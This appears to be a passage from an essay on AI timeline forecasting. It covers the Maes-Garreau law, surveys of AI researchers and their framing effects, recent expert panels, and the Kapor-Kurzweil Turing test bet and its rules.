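In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for people who had publicly predicted uploading, and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, quoted in Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the years matched in every case. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed the same hope in forecasts of other technologies. In 2007 Kelly proposed a law, named after Maes and Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

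Maes did not keep her data, so Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and tried again. About half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100. This is weak support for the law, because half is not most, and any date in the next 60 years fits the law for a 40-year-old who expects to live to 100.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the idea on a larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint of any range. In 55 cases, he and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of these predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's estimated death. If predictions were spread evenly from 30 years before death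 to 30 years after, about 17% would fall within that window.

If Maes was right, a 60-year-old forecaster should predict a wait about 30 years shorter than a 30-year-old does. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero. Yudkowsky is a clear exception to the law, since he was 18 when he chose 2008.

Armstrong and Sotala examined forecasts of human-level AI, but Maes had asked about uploading. AI Impacts points out that people are thought to skew their forecasts because they hope to escape death. Uploading might save them directly, while a machine that merely equals a person would not. Maes could therefore have been right about uploading even though Armstrong and Sotala found no such effect for human-level AI.

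The same collection supports Finney better than it supports Maes. Of the 95 dated predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups.

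Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation and calculated the share of predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead. It was 54% among researchers who worked on general AI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Finney's rule therefore fits the kind of people he was writing to much better than it fits AI researchers as a whole.

It also describes published predictions better than private opinions, because someone who expects AI in 80 years has little reason to announce it. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Donald Michie polled the audience of a London lecture series in 1972, and most respondents thought human-level AI would take 50 years or more. Armstrong's method counted a whole survey as one prediction, at the median answer, so a large group of sceptics could count for no more than one enthusiast. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions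 Dataset* finds that people who make public statements predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys.

### Every task and every occupation

Surveys reach people who would never publish a forecast, but their answers depend heavily on how the question describes the event. In autumn 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some about tasks and others about occupations:

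| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

For both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

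These answers are in the wrong order. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than 2047, but respondents put it 69 years later. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had a similar gap. Its 352 respondents put full automation of labour 122 years away, but expected machines to be able to do every task in about 45 years.

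Some of the gap is probably a framing effect, in which people give different answers to different descriptions of the same thing. Grace and colleagues found a clear case within the task question. They asked half the respondents to name the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half to give the chance for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The forecast for the same event was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The occupation question may have had a similar effect. Respondents had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that machines would take over last. Having a vivid example of a difficult job in mind could have made a distant date seem natural.

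Some of the gap may also exist because respondents pictured different events for the two questions. Only the task question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who feared a world war could consistently give a later date for occupations. Other respondents may have thought of robots with skilled hands when they read "occupation", but only of mental work when they read "task". They may also have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instructions. Each of these events could come much later than machines that are merely able to do the work.

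The two explanations could both be true, and the survey can't separate them. A researcher could learn more by asking the same people both questions and pointing out any contradiction in their answers. Those who then changed an answer would have been reacting to the wording, while those who defended the difference could say which event they meant.

Changing the wording of the question moved the forecast date more than a year of AI progress did. Asking about every "occupation" instead of every "task" changed the median by 69 years. The median for every task moved by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

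These medians are now mainly of historical interest. The same respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI did so in three, proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A question this narrow at least lets people measure the forecast's error.

### The newest forecasts

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that used a much more detailed criterion. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that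 such a system existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) expected it in 2047.

The experts gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree this century, and they put half of that 80% before 2050 and three quarters of it before 2065. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. With that chance included, the date with even odds is about 2057, because an overall chance of 50% is 62.5% of the 80%. Either year could accurately be reported as the experts' forecast.

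The panel also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028, both about 20 years earlier than their dates for general professional work. This gap is much easier to justify than the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations, because software is only one kind of work, while the general criterion requires AI to do well in every occupation.

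If the criterion includes the panel's agreement, the question can be settled, but respondents then have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's account of an earlier survey of the panel, needed a correction because the institute had misinterpreted answers to a question of this kind. Expecting 30% of a panel to call progress rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance.

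Some forecasters have moved their dates several times within two years. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published a scenario in which AI automated coding and then became superintelligent during 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had postponed its dates, putting superintelligence in 2034. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The main new evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI, which found that development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in previous years.

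The dates 2034, 2028 and 2027 are forecasts for superintelligence, an automated coder and an intelligence explosion respectively, so drawing a trend line through them would repeat the mistake Yudkowsky made in 1997. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and a colleague moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, TheZvi reviewed the November updates and included a section headed "Time Until What?" because forecasters were still using different milestones.

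### Betting on a written criterion

The Extropians had long thought that betting would make forecasters more careful. Hanson had proposed markets in scientific and technical predictions, and the Foresight Exchange launched one online in the 1990s using play money. A trader buys a coupon that pays one unit if a claim proves true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.3 implies roughly a 30% chance. Every claim has a written text and a judge, so people can't sensibly trade on "the singularity" until someone has written down what the judge should look for. Play money is a weak incentive, especially for a claim that might take 30 years to settle.

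In 2002 Kelly and the writer Stewart Brand started Long Bets, where people wager real money and the winnings go to charity. Wired reported that the project would keep the terms of each wager public until it was settled. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet that none would.

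*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules:

- A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or appoint someone, and the third member should hold a middle position.
- Three judges each exchange text messages with one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. This makes 24 hours of interviews.
- At least two judges must decide that the computer is human.
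- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.
- The computer has until the end of 2029.

These rules have already been useful. In 2014, contest organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) explained that the contest had not used the test specified in the bet, and Kurzweil himself was unimpressed by the program. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations did not settle the bet either.

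Even so, the rules do not say how many trials a program must pass in a full session, which has at least three, so the committee would have to decide. The number matters even for a program so convincing that judges can only rank the candidates at random, with each judge naming the lowest-ranked one as the machine. Such a program would pass a single trial only 56% of the time, because it would often rank below two of the people by chance. Over three trials, it would have a 92% chance of passing at least one but only an 18% chance of passing all three.

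The definition of a human has also become awkward. It excludes any judge or interviewee who has enhanced their intelligence with machine intelligence, even by using an external computer. A strict reading would rule out anyone who relies on an AI assistant.

The bet was still open in December 2026. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported in May that Kurzweil stood by 2029 and thought it might be conservative. In October 2025, the forecast for Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, was an 85% chance that he would win. In July 2025, the probability was 60% on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a market that pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner.

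A program could be intelligent enough and still lose. Commenters on *AGI When?*, another prediction market, argued that no company would train an AI to lie well enough about being human. The AI would have to invent a life story and hide any ability that no person has. If Kapor won for this reason, we would learn little from the result about when machines equal people, and nothing about when they surpass them.

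The bet also excludes most of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence. The computer may emulate neurons but may not include a biological human, so an enhanced person or a human-computer team cannot enter. Like the Feynman Grand Prize for nanotechnology, the bet has a criterion that judges can apply, but meeting it would not necessarily cause an upheaval. Kurzweil expected 16 years to pass between the Turing test and the singularity.

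Some newer tests are more closely tied to the economic consequences. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposed giving an AI or a skilled professional a computer with a web browser and video calls, to find out whether the AI can do knowledge work. The AI would not have to pretend to be a person.

Forecasters can also estimate the gap between two thresholds directly. In October 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus (2022) was that an AI would pass a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges in May 2029. On another Metaculus question, 41 forecasters expected general AI about 16 months after a program passed the "silver" version of the Turing test. If they are right, the choice between those two events makes little difference to the forecast date, though it would matter if the gap were Kurzweil's 16 years.
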